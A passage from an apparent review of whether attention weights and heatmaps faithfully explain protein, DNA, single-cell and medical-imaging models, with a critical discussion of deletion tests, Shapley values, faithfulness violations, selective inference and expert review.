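$$P(\text{contact}_{ij}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{h=1}^{660} \beta_h \tilde A^{(h)}_{ij}\Big), \qquad \tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij} - \frac{A_{i\cdot}\, A_{\cdot j}}{A_{\cdot\cdot}} .$$

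The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The second formula corrects for background attention by subtracting the value expected from the totals for row $i$ and column $j$. Without this correction, positions that receive attention from almost everywhere would seem to be in contact with everything. Rao and colleagues fitted the coefficients $\beta_h$ to known structures, with a penalty that pushes coefficients to zero, and about 102 heads kept a nonzero coefficient.

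Researchers usually score such a map by checking the $L/2$ highest-ranked pairs that lie at least 24 positions apart, where $L$ is the protein's length, so they check 100 pairs for a protein of 200 amino acids. The regression was right for 53.3% of such pairs, and a plain average of the ten best heads did better.

Thorstenson, an independent researcher, reduced the need for known structures further. The method ranks the heads on only ten proteins, averages the best few without fitting any weights, and applies the average to other proteins. Thorstenson compared it with the Categorical Jacobian, a mutation-based method from Zhang and colleagues (2024). This method replaces each amino acid in turn with each of the 19 alternatives and records how the network's predictions change at every other position. If $\ell_{j,b}$ is the network's score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$, then

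$$J_{i,a,j,b} = \ell_{j,b}(\text{sequence with } a \text{ at position } i) - \ell_{j,b}(\text{original sequence}) .$$

Combining these changes over all $a$ and $b$ gives one number for each pair of positions. For a protein with 200 positions, this method takes about 3,800 runs of the network, while the attention method takes one.

Averaged attention was 9 percentage points more precise than the Jacobian for the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, on 29 proteins unlikely to be in the model's training data. The comparison slightly favours attention, since the Jacobian uses no known structures. Both methods scored 30 to 36 points lower than on an older benchmark, where the Jacobian had reached 73.3%. Thorstenson treats this drop as an upper limit on how much overlap between training and test proteins raised the older results, because the new proteins may also be harder. Both methods failed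 on two models that process a sequence in only one direction, so not every protein model stores contacts in its attention.

These results are good evidence that the weights contain information about protein structure, because researchers select heads on one set of proteins, predict contacts in another, and check the predictions against measured structures. Zhang and colleagues also found that the Jacobian had a precision of 0.80 on their benchmark, against 0.61 for a purely statistical method of detecting linked mutations, so the network had learned more than the simpler method could extract. The practical value is limited because, as Thorstenson points out, models trained directly on known structures predict contacts much more accurately.

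The same results don't explain why a protein model gave a particular output. The selection keeps the heads that agree with known contacts, whether or not the output depends on those heads. The Jacobian comes closer to an explanation, since it measures how a change at one position affects the prediction at another. Suppose the model's prediction at position 40 depends on position 90, although the two aren't in contact in the folded protein. A faithful map should show that link, but a contact test would count it as an error. When attention beats the Jacobian in such a test, it predicts the protein's contacts better, but it doesn't necessarily explain the model's output better.

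One could test whether the model uses its contact heads by switching them off and measuring how well it still fills in hidden amino acids. Vig and colleagues did not try this, and they made no causal claim.

### Motifs in DNA

DNA language models are trained similarly on the four bases of the genome. In 2021, Ji and colleagues introduced DNABERT, which was trained on the human genome and treats short runs of bases as words. *Foundation models in molecular biology* gives an example with three-base words, in which ATGGCT becomes ATG, TGG, GGC and GCT. Most bases belong to several of these overlapping words, so an attention plot has to combine the words' weights into one score per base.

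Later papers have presented such plots as explanations. *Large language models and their applications in bioinformatics* credits DNABERT with "interpretable results via its attention mechanisms". *BertSNR*, which describes a DNA language model that locates the sites where regulatory proteins bind, plots attention weights "to show their influence on the model's predictions". In its example, a randomly chosen sequence, attention was scattered in the early layers and converged on the known binding site in the last two. But showing influence on the prediction would have required altering the site and running the model again.

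In *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae*, Piroozeh, Akerman and colleagues (2026) used attention to search for motifs, short patterns that recur in sequences with the same function. They studied replication origins, the places where yeast cells start copying their DNA. Yeast is a good test case because biologists already know the main motif, WTTTATRTTTW, where W stands for A or T and R for A or G. The motif alone doesn't make an origin. An extended 17-base version has more than 12,000 matches in the yeast genome, but only about 500 of them are working origins.

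Piroozeh and colleagues trained DNABERT to distinguish 325 confirmed replication origins from other stretches of yeast DNA, each 500 bases long. They located up to four peaks per sequence in the classification token's last-layer attention, cut out 20 bases around each peak, and ran a standard motif-finding program on the fragments. In the test-set origins that the model classified correctly, the program found TTTTTWTTTATRTTT, which contains the first ten of the known motif's eleven positions.

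This is evidence that attention peaks tend to fall on the motif. It is less clear how much attention contributed to the discovery, because the motif finder is designed to detect recurring patterns on its own, and 298 of the 325 origins contain a match to the extended motif. Fragments cut at random from the same origins would be a useful comparison. Piroozeh and colleagues did examine peaks in sequences that the model had correctly rejected, and found no significant motif there.

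Other results in the study suggest that the model uses more than the motif. When the researchers retrained the model with non-origins that also contained the motif, accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.72, as expected if the first model had relied partly on the motif. They then tested the first model on origins whose bases they had shuffled at random, which preserves the proportions of the four bases but destroys their order. The AUROC for telling real origins from shuffled ones was 0.69, compared with 0.90 for telling them from ordinary yeast DNA. Piroozeh and colleagues concluded that differences in base composition had contributed substantially to the original performance. Composition is a property of the whole sequence, so a plot with a few sharp peaks can't display it, and someone who relied on the plot would overestimate the motif's importance.

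The researchers repeated the work with DNABERT-2, a successor that cuts DNA into non-overlapping words of varying length. It was almost as accurate, at 0.81 and 0.72, but its attention maps had no distinct peaks, so they could not repeat the motif search. Instead, they used methods that alter the input: removing the known motif from origins, shuffling the words, and calculating SHAP scores. Removing the motif from DNABERT's input as well would have shown directly whether its attention peaks mark the parts of the sequence it used.

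### Networks of genes in single cells

scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells. Their tokens are genes, and Geneformer receives each cell as a list of genes ranked by activity. Attention gives a weight for every pair of genes, and researchers have read these weights as a gene regulatory network, a diagram of which genes switch others on or off. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), the developers of both models highlighted this use, and later studies adopted attention weights as a stand-in for regulation without rigorous validation.

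Researchers often check the network against TRRUST, a database of known regulatory pairs. Kendiukhov's results depended heavily on the data and the measure. In kidney cells, scGPT's attention reached an AUROC of 0.86 with 200 cells and 0.93 with 3,000. But when Kendiukhov kept only each gene's 100 strongest links, as one would to draw a network, agreement with the database fell in all nine runs as the number of cells rose from 200 to 1,000. Only 51 of about 3.7 million candidate pairs were in the database, so a method can rank known pairs far above average and still leave nearly all of them out of the network. In brain cells, both models were close to chance, but so were programs designed to infer gene networks, which suggests that the database was a poor standard for that tissue.

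### Which genes respond when one is silenced?

Experiments are a better standard than a database. Kendiukhov used published data on more than 640,000 cells from K562, a human leukaemia cell line, in which another group had silenced 2,024 genes one at a time. If attention captures regulation, the genes it links most strongly to a silenced gene should be the ones whose activity changes. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by the strength of this link and calculated the AUROC for identifying those that changed. The main test used layer 13 of an 18-layer Geneformer model. Kendiukhov had chosen that layer beforehand from the brain data.

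Kendiukhov compared attention with correlation, which measures how closely the activity of two genes rises and falls together across untreated cells. He also tried three statistics that describe one gene at a time: how much its activity varies between cells, its average activity, and its dropout rate, which is the share of cells in which its activity goes undetected. The table includes a second cell line, RPE1, from the retina, with attention taken from layer 15.

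| Score | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| Average activity | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Variance | 0.88 | 0.866 |
| Three single-gene statistics combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In K562 cells, a large network trained on about 30 million cells did no better than a correlation calculated from a single dataset. Ranking genes by their variance beat attention easily, even though a gene's variance is the same whichever gene the experiment silences and so contains no information about regulation between pairs. Genes whose activity varies a lot seem to change after almost any intervention, so a ranking can do well by placing them at the top. Attention may have scored 0.704 largely for the same reason.

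The comparison with variance isn't exact, because Kendiukhov calculated the K562 figures for single-gene statistics on 151 silenced genes and those for attention on 280. The last two rows avoid this problem. They come from a logistic regression that predicted which genes would change, using 559,720 pairs of a silenced gene and a possible target in K562 cells. Kendiukhov tested it on silenced genes left out of training. Adding attention to the three statistics changed the AUROC by −0.0004 (95% interval −0.001 to 0). Kendiukhov obtained much the same result with a nonlinear model and with target genes held out as well.

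Another test leaves some doubt about whether attention adds nothing. Kendiukhov matched each gene that changed with five that didn't but had similar average activity, variance and dropout rate. Single-gene statistics should help little within these matched sets, but attention still had an AUROC of 0.609 in K562 cells and 0.568 in RPE1 cells. A regression on the same sets again found no gain from adding attention. These findings are hard to reconcile, but the 0.609 appears to be an average over separate rankings, one per silenced gene, while the regression pools all pairs. If attention weights run higher for some silenced genes than for others, they could rank targets slightly better than chance within each experiment and still not improve the pooled regression. Imperfect matching could also explain the 0.609, but the effect is small in either case.

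### Does attention only capture co-expression?

In the preprint's supplementary analyses of K562 cells, the attention weights in layer 15 identified known regulatory pairs from TRRUST with an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.649 for correlation. When Kendiukhov controlled for the correlation between the two genes, 97% of the association between attention and the known pairs remained, so co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active in the same cells, can't account for most of it. The preprint's title nevertheless describes attention as capturing co-expression.

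Controlling for the properties of single genes had a much larger effect. In layer 13, the AUROC for known pairs fell from 0.66 to 0.54, losing about 76% of its margin above chance, while the AUROC for correlation barely changed. The supplement accordingly restates the title's claim to say that attention captures structured biological signals, including regulatory ones, but that these signals are redundant with single-gene statistics for predicting the effects of silencing a gene.

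Attention also differs by layer. Weights in the first layer matched physically interacting protein pairs better than correlation did (0.640 versus 0.562), and known regulatory pairs became easier to find in later layers. As in the protein results, the weights of some layers reflect known biology. But biologists usually want a gene network so they can predict what an intervention will do, and for that purpose Kendiukhov found that attention was no better than simple statistics calculated without a neural network.

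Attention weights may fail because they leave out the value vectors. Kendiukhov tried including them by comparing the weighted averages that two genes receive, but this did worse, with an AUROC of at most 0.587 for predicting the effects of silencing. This result doesn't rule out the explanation, because two genes have similar averages if they draw on the same third genes, whether or not one contributes to the other. A more direct test would measure the size of the contribution $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ that gene $j$ makes to gene $i$.

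### Switching off the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov also tried to test whether Geneformer uses the heads that look regulatory. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well each recovered known regulatory pairs, switched off the top-ranked ones, and recalculated the AUROC for predicting the effects of gene silencing in K562 cells. The baseline AUROC was 0.704.

| Heads switched off | Top-ranked | Random |
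|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.704 | 0.701 |
| 20 | 0.703 | 0.697 |
| 50 | 0.701 | 0.704 |

Switching off the top-ranked heads caused no statistically significant changes. Switching off 20 random heads caused a significant drop, so Kendiukhov concluded that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones. But that drop was only 0.007, and switching off 50 random heads caused no significant drop. The result seems to depend on which heads were randomly chosen.

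More seriously, some of the components disabled in the experiment may have been unable to affect the AUROC. Switching off all 18 heads in layer 14 left it exactly at its baseline, as did disabling the feed-forward blocks in layers 13 to 15, which process each gene separately after the attention step. This would be expected if the AUROC was calculated from layer 13's attention weights, because nothing later in the network can change them. The baseline of 0.704 is the figure for that layer, and disabling the feed-forward block in layer 8, which comes earlier, did lower the AUROC significantly.

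If this reading is correct, many of the "regulatory" heads could not have affected the result. Known regulatory pairs are easiest to find in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads probably come after layer 13, while a random selection would include more heads from early layers. The difference between the two groups may then be due only to which layers the heads are in.

The experiment also measured the wrong outcome for testing faithfulness, which concerns the model's own output. The AUROC measures how well attention weights match a laboratory experiment. In a separate check, Kendiukhov did measure the model's output. Giving every gene equal attention in the top-ranked regulatory heads changed the output 23 times as much as doing the same in an equal number of random heads. By that measure, the model relies more on the regulatory heads, although heads near the end of a network may affect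 its output more because of their position. Kendiukhov interprets the check only as proof that the interventions had a real effect.

### How firm are the single-cell results?

The figures for K562 cells are not fully consistent. In the main comparison, attention and correlation differ by 0.001 across 280 silenced genes (p = 0.73). Elsewhere the preprint reports an average advantage of 0.060 for attention over correlation, also across 280 silenced genes (95% interval 0.040 to 0.080). These numbers can't both describe the same comparison. A difference in layer doesn't seem to explain the larger advantage, because layer 15, the best in the main analysis, has an advantage of only 0.040. A supplementary table also gives the best layer an AUROC of 0.787, instead of 0.743, on a slightly smaller set of genes.

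It is therefore uncertain whether attention only equals correlation in K562 cells or does somewhat better. The main conclusion holds either way, because even 0.787 is well below the 0.887 for variance in the same table.

The comparison with correlation also changes from one experiment to another. Attention clearly beat correlation in RPE1 cells, across more than 1,000 silenced genes. It scored 0.55 to correlation's 0.65 in an experiment on K562 cells, where 77 genes were activated rather than silenced. Two smaller experiments, on immune cells and neurons, had only seven usable genes each, too few to draw a conclusion from. In RPE1 cells, too, the single-gene statistics did better than attention, and attention added almost nothing to them. A paper that tested attention only in those cells and only against correlation would have missed this and could have reported a success.

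These results all come from a single-author preprint, and the inconsistencies are a good reason for another group to repeat the analysis. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that there is no decisive positive control, meaning nobody has shown that this kind of test would detect true regulatory links if a model had learned them. Silencing a gene also has indirect effects, so many of the genes whose expression changes are not direct targets. The results are strong evidence against using Geneformer's attention to predict the effects of silencing a gene, but weaker evidence that its attention contains no specific information about which genes regulate which.

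## How can an attention heatmap be tested, and where do the tests go wrong?

The right test for a heatmap depends on what someone claims it shows.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What this evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Location: the red area covers the tumour | Expert annotations or special stains | Whether the prediction depended on that area |
| Faithfulness: the prediction depended on the red area | Removing inputs or switching off parts of the model, then measuring its output | Whether the model is right about the disease |
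| Stability: a newly trained model would give the same map | Retraining from different random numbers or on different data | Whether any of the maps is faithful |
| Discovery: the red area reveals something about the disease or molecule | An experiment or an independent measurement | Whether the model used it |

Yadav and Subbian tested stability with 1,000 retrained networks, and Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tested faithfulness by patch flipping. Even the right kind of test can give misleading results.

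### Agreement with annotations

An annotation shows where an expert sees the disease. A map that agrees with it is plausible, but the network may have used something else. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because either the network or the map could be at fault. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, trained several slide models to find breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes and measured how well each model's attention picked out the annotated tumour, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The standard model with attention pooling scored 93.2. A transformer called TransMIL scored only 28.2, but it classified the slides almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), so it probably did use the tumour and its attention map failed to show this.

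Researchers can test a heatmap more rigorously by creating the evidence it should highlight. *HexMIL* (2026) describes a network that detects CT scans altered with AI, where the altered region is known exactly. The network's highest attention fell inside that region in 92.6% of cases, compared with 82.6% for Grad-CAM. If the alteration leaves no trace elsewhere in the scan, only that region distinguishes an altered scan from a genuine one, so checking where attention falls comes close to testing faithfulness. Diseased organs rarely allow such a clean comparison. The test also fails for some network designs. In a version whose patches exchanged information through self-attention, the weights no longer corresponded to places in the scan.

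### Removing inputs creates unfamiliar cases

A deletion test can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, such as the photographs with black patches that *F-Fidelity* (2024) describes. If the model's confidence falls, the cause could be the missing information or the patches themselves.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this familiar objection misses the main problem. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing part of the input is clearly what changed the output. They worry that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, when its output on unfamiliar inputs also depends on the random numbers used to start training and on the developers' technical choices.

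They illustrate this with a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a special mask token, which never appeared in training. If the model gives "superb" a 0.9 probability of being positive and happens to give the mask token 0.5, the word seems to raise the probability by 0.4. If another random start led the model to give the mask token 0.95, the same word would seem to lower the probability by 0.05, even though the model had learned the same thing about "superb".

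Hase and colleagues propose training the model on reduced inputs so that such inputs are familiar when it is tested. They added to the training data a copy of each text with most of its words removed at random, and kept the same label. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, and missing words disrupted the models much less. But the method requires training a new model, so a hospital could not use it to examine the one it already has.

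Explanations for molecules are particularly hard to test because removing part of a molecule leaves a different molecule. *GInX-Eval* (2023) examined networks that represent molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds. When the researchers kept only the parts of toxic molecules that an explanation had highlighted, the network's internal representations of these fragments were closer to those of non-toxic molecules. An explanation could therefore fail a sufficiency test even if it had found the right fragment. The faithfulness scores also varied with the dataset and with how the researchers removed connections from the graph.

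### Redundant inputs look unimportant

Suppose a slide contains two patches of tumour, and a model predicts cancer with a probability of 1 if it receives at least one of them and 0 otherwise. Removing either patch alone doesn't change the prediction, so a test that removes one input at a time gives both patches a score of 0. A heatmap that highlights both patches would get the worst possible comprehensiveness score if the test removed only the top patch, but a perfect sufficiency score if the test kept only that patch.

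Attention pooling makes this problem worse. When a patch is removed, the softmax redistributes its weight among the rest, so if a slide has 100 similar tumour patches and 50 are removed, the other 50 can still produce nearly the same prediction. Removing inputs in both orders, highest attention first and lowest attention first, until none are left gives a fairer test than a single measurement early in the removal.

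Shapley values, which come from game theory, offer another solution. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one by one. In the example, whichever tumour patch is added first raises the probability from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. Each patch comes first in half the orders, so each gets a score of 0.5. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that this method accounts for how a region's importance can depend on which other regions are present. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Twenty patches already form more than a million combinations, so researchers have to approximate the values for images.

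Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that, except in a degenerate case, neither attention weights nor scores from removing one input at a time can be Shapley values. They also proved that attention flow, which treats the attention weights as capacities in a network of pipes, gives Shapley values within each layer. But attention flow is calculated from the weights alone, so like rollout it leaves out the value vectors.

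### Evidence against a prediction can look like evidence for it

In the three-patch slide example, the patch with the most attention counted against the diagnosis. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. Their test takes the input $x^*$ with the largest explanation score $w(x^*)$, ignoring the sign, and removes it. If $f(x)$ is the model's confidence in its original prediction, the change is

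$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*) ,$$

and the explanation commits a violation if $w(x^*) \cdot \Delta C < 0$. For raw attention, a violation simply means that the model became more confident after losing its most-attended input.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods, eight model architectures and nine datasets of text or questions about images. They removed each input in three ways and averaged the results to reduce the effect of unfamiliar inputs. The table shows the share of violations for some of the methods. The simpler models are recurrent and convolutional networks for text, plus two older networks for questions about images.

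| Explanation | Simpler models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.434 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention times gradient, one layer | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | – | 0.212 |

In transformers, raw attention was hardly better than random scores. Yet it did much better than random in the usual deletion tests, where its average comprehensiveness was 0.136, compared with 0.028 for random scores. Attention could pick out inputs that mattered without showing whether they supported or opposed the prediction. Liu and colleagues explain that the usual tests remove many inputs at once, which can hide an error about the most important one.

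They attribute the success of gradient-weighted attention largely to its ability to show the direction of an input's effect, but their own breakdown suggests that this is only part of the reason. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 0.31 and attention times gradient had a rate of 0.02. Keeping only the sign of the gradient gave 0.16, while keeping only its size gave 0.15, even though the resulting map has no negative values. Size alone also did better than sign alone on the other two datasets in this comparison. The gradient probably also helps to pick out a more influential input, and the most influential inputs tend to support the prediction.

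The test counts a tiny change in confidence the same as a large one, so when the evidence is redundant, the sign of the change may be little more than noise. Liu and colleagues also tested transformers only on questions about images, so the difference between the two columns partly reflects the task. But violations became more common when they added layers to the simpler text models, which suggests that depth also contributes.

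### Comparisons without a baseline

A drop in confidence after deletion is hard to interpret without a random baseline, as in Joshi and Hauskrecht's masking test. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can mislead when a text model is applied to a new kind of text, and recommended comparing every explanation with random scores.

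Random search is a harder baseline to beat than random scores. It tries many random selections of words and keeps the one with the best deletion score. Hase and colleagues gave random search and several established methods the same amount of computation on six text datasets. Only their own new search method, which improves its selection step by step, consistently beat random search. But a method that searches for a high deletion score will naturally find one, so the score is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easy it is to optimise such scores.

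In other settings, the best baseline is a simple calculation that doesn't use attention, such as Kendiukhov's gene-level statistics. For a classifier, it can be a plain average, as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights. In *HexMIL*, averaging patches within each slice of a scan and then averaging the slices raised the AUROC by 9.6 percentage points over a simpler network. This averaging used no attention, so the weights in the heatmap can't explain the gain.

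### Seven maps of breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how far the result of a deletion test depends on how researchers run it. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled no lesion, benign or malignant, with 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their network processes each slice of the scan with a vision transformer and combines the slices with a second transformer. It was a weak classifier, with 57% accuracy, though it recognised malignant cases better, with an AUROC of 0.81.

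The comparison covered seven kinds of map and a random ranking. Two of the maps were last-layer attention and attention rollout. The other five use gradients: Grad-CAM, gradient attention rollout, Grad-SAM (which weights attention maps by their gradients), HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients) and GMAR (a rollout that weights the heads by their gradients).

In their main test, Poolpol and colleagues removed patches in order of importance, 5% at a time, and calculated the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. They removed patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white (both with values outside the range of real scans), filling them with the darkest value in the same scan, and attention masking, which leaves them out of the transformer's calculation.

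They also averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes to make a version that doesn't depend on the class. The last column of the table compares these versions with the two attention maps. All figures are averages over the classes. GMAR is missing because the paper gives two different values for it in the same setting, 0.412 and 0.445.

| Map | Black | Darkest value | White | Masking | Masking, no class |
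|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last-layer attention | – | – | – | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | – | – | 0.413 |

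When patches were blacked out, no method stood out from the random ranking. A network that gave the same output for every damaged scan would average one third over three classes, and all the values in that column are close to this. The black patches may have disrupted the network so badly that the order in which they were added hardly mattered. Someone who ran only this test would have concluded that none of the maps was faithful, but with attention masking, the best two maps were far better than random.

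Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the test removes patches, but their figures don't support this for the top two methods, gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM. Gradient attention rollout led by 0.001 with black patches, Grad-CAM led by 0.004 and 0.010 with two other replacements, and they tied with masking. When only the first 30% of patches removed were counted, gradient attention rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117, where lower is better. In an insertion test, where higher is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.637 and gradient attention rollout 0.621. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in all these comparisons, so the changes in which method led could easily be due to chance. The removal method did clearly change how well the test could tell good maps from random ones.

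Switching from class-specific to general maps made a much larger difference. Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which put it last among the maps in the table and within the margin of error of the random ranking. Last-layer attention scored 0.407, which was clearly better than random and about as good as the best general versions of the gradient-based maps. Poolpol and colleagues infer that some of the advantage of gradient-based maps comes from class information.

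This is a fair way to compare the mechanisms, but the general versions discard the class, which a radiologist needs to know when asking why the network predicted cancer. They also use absolute gradients, so they discard the direction of the evidence. Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the best way to construct such maps.

The maps' appearance did not predict their scores well. In the malignant case shown in the paper, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM's was the most diffuse, yet Grad-CAM scored much better than Grad-SAM and HiResCAM over the whole test set. The study covers one network and one task, so its ranking of the methods may not apply elsewhere, but it gives good reason to report how a deletion test removes patches and to include a random ranking in every test.

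### Do highly attended patches differ from normal tissue?

A pathologist may want to know whether a red patch is abnormal. A researcher can pick a patch with high attention, compare it with normal tissue and calculate a p-value, but an ordinary p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the patch without looking at the data.

Suppose a measurement of healthy patches varies only by random noise and follows a standard normal distribution. About 2.3% of the values exceed 2. If a network selects only patches with values above 2, and one of them has a value of 2.1, a one-sided test that ignores this selection gives p = 0.018, which looks significant. But about 79% of the selected patches have a value of at least 2.1, so this patch is unremarkable among them. To be significant at the 5% level after selection, its value would have to exceed about 3.05.

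Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, extend this reasoning to slide models. They select a patch if its attention score exceeds a fixed threshold, find the most similar patches in a collection of normal tissue, and choose the most central of these as the reference. The test measures the distance between the two patches' vectors,

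$$T = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{patch}} - x_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma} ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise. The null hypothesis is that the two patches differ only by noise. The corrected p-value is

$$p = P\left(T \ge t_{\text{observed}} \mid \text{same selections}\right) ,$$

so it compares the observed distance only with those that would have led to the same choices.

To calculate it, Hashimoto and colleagues vary only the distance between the two patches, keeping the direction of their difference and the rest of the data fixed. They find the distances at which the patch would still receive high attention and the procedure would still choose the same reference. They then restrict the null distribution to these distances and calculate what share of it is at least as large as the observed distance.

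The correction accounts for two selections, which can have opposite effects. Choosing a patch for its high attention can make it seem unusual, which inflates significance. Comparing it with a reference chosen for similarity reduces the distance between them and hides real differences. In ordinary simulations the second effect was stronger, so the uncorrected test found too few differences. It produced far too many false positives only when Hashimoto and colleagues raised the attention threshold to the top 0.01% of normal cases and stopped restricting the reference to similar patches. The corrected test kept the false-positive rate close to 5% in both situations.

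Hashimoto and colleagues then tried the corrected test on lymph-node slides from one medical centre. Of the cancer slides, they included only those with large metastases. On 30 normal slides, the network selected 297 patches, and the test found 3.7% of them significantly different from normal tissue. On nine cancer slides, the network selected 1,962 patches, and the test found 57.0% significantly different. With the standard Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of possible choices, only 11.7% were significant. They didn't run the uncorrected test on these slides, so the experiment doesn't show how much the correction changed the results.

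The test can miss real differences, so some of the remaining 43% of patches may be abnormal. A fold in the tissue or an unusual stain could also make a patch significant, so a significant patch isn't necessarily tumour. The exact guarantee assumes normally distributed noise of known size, but the researchers had to estimate that size for real slides. Even if these assumptions hold, the test only checks whether the tissue is unusual, and the model may have based its prediction on something else.

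### Models rebuilt to give better maps

Some researchers change the model so that its map carries more information. Javed, Juyal and colleagues, in *Additive MIL*, score each patch before adding up the results. If $a_k$ is the attention weight of patch $k$, $h_k$ its vector and $\psi$ the patch classifier, the output is

$$y = \sum_k \psi(a_k h_k) ,$$

so a map of the individual terms shows exactly how the model put its output together. Chraki and colleagues tested such a model on artificial sets of digits with known evidence for and against each label. On a scale where 100 is perfect, its patch scores reached 76.8 in one task, compared with 53.4 for its attention weights, though results varied widely between training runs.

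Jung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *ReaMIL*, train a model to reach high confidence from a few selected patches and to find no support for the correct label in the rest. They then count how many selected patches the model needs to reach 90% confidence. On average it needed 8.2 for lung cancer (out of about 6,000 per slide), 16.0 for breast cancer and 7.2 for prostate cancer. The AUROC was slightly higher than without this training, for example 0.983 instead of 0.969 for lung cancer. They report no patch counts for ordinary models, so it's unclear how much the training reduced the number.

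Chraki and colleagues' model, CAR-MIL, has a second set of attention weights. Training keeps these close to the first set but makes them weaken the evidence for the correct label, so the second map should show evidence against that label. In the same digit task, the two maps together scored 89.7, compared with 53.1 for ordinary attention, where low weights were treated as opposing evidence. Running an ordinary model on one digit at a time, as in the Single method for slides, scored 87.7 without retraining. On the lymph-node slides, CAR-MIL scored 94.8 or 91.7 for agreement with the annotated tumour, depending on the version, compared with 93.2 for the standard model.

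## What do clinicians and scientists take from these heatmaps?

Applied researchers more often check a heatmap by asking one or two experts whether the highlighted regions make sense than by running deletion tests on the model. Doctors and biologists are also the intended readers of these maps, so it matters what they conclude from the maps and whether the maps improve their decisions.

### Asking a pathologist

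Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging deep learning for prognostic stratification of hepatocellular carcinoma using histopathological images*, trained a slide model with attention pooling to predict which patients with liver cancer would die. Its AUROC was 0.800 on held-out slides from the main dataset and 0.704 on slides from their own hospital. They rank the patches by attention in their heatmaps and treat the highest-ranked patches as those that contributed most to the prediction.

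Two pathologists independently judged whether high attention coincided with relevant features, such as dense tumour cells or necrosis (dead tissue), and settled disagreements by discussion. Neither knew the patients' outcomes or the model's predictions. They did not score the maps, and the article doesn't report how many they reviewed or whether any failed this check.

Blinding removes one source of error, because a pathologist who knows that a patient died can easily find a reason for it in the highlighted tissue. But the two pathologists still saw which regions were red, so they knew where they were supposed to find something. On a slide that is mostly tumour, a patch chosen at random would often contain tumour too. A stricter review would hide the colours, mix patches with high and low attention, and ask the pathologists to pick out the informative ones. Even that would only show that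 the heatmap is plausible, because a pathologist can recognise necrosis but cannot tell from the slide whether the model relied on it.

Blinding reviewers to the model's prediction also prevents them from judging whether the highlighted tissue supports it. In the liver study, the high-attention patches shown for a patient who survived include a dividing cell and necrosis. Both usually suggest an aggressive tumour, so if the model predicted survival, these patches may have counted against its prediction. The pathologists could have identified both features correctly without noticing that they conflicted with the prediction.

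Innani, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable artificial intelligence based determination of glioma IDH mutation status*, added a number to the expert review. Their model predicts from a slide whether a brain tumour has a mutation in an IDH gene, which doctors need to know for the diagnosis. Its AUROC was at least 0.95 on two outside datasets. Two neuropathologists, both co-authors, described the high-attention regions in 24 heatmaps. The team turned these descriptions into lists of features that were present or absent and calculated Cohen's kappa,

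$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} ,$$

where $p_o$ is the share of judgements on which the two experts agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.61, which Innani and colleagues call substantial agreement. It shows that the experts largely saw the same things in the tissue. They might have agreed just as well about regions that someone had picked at random.

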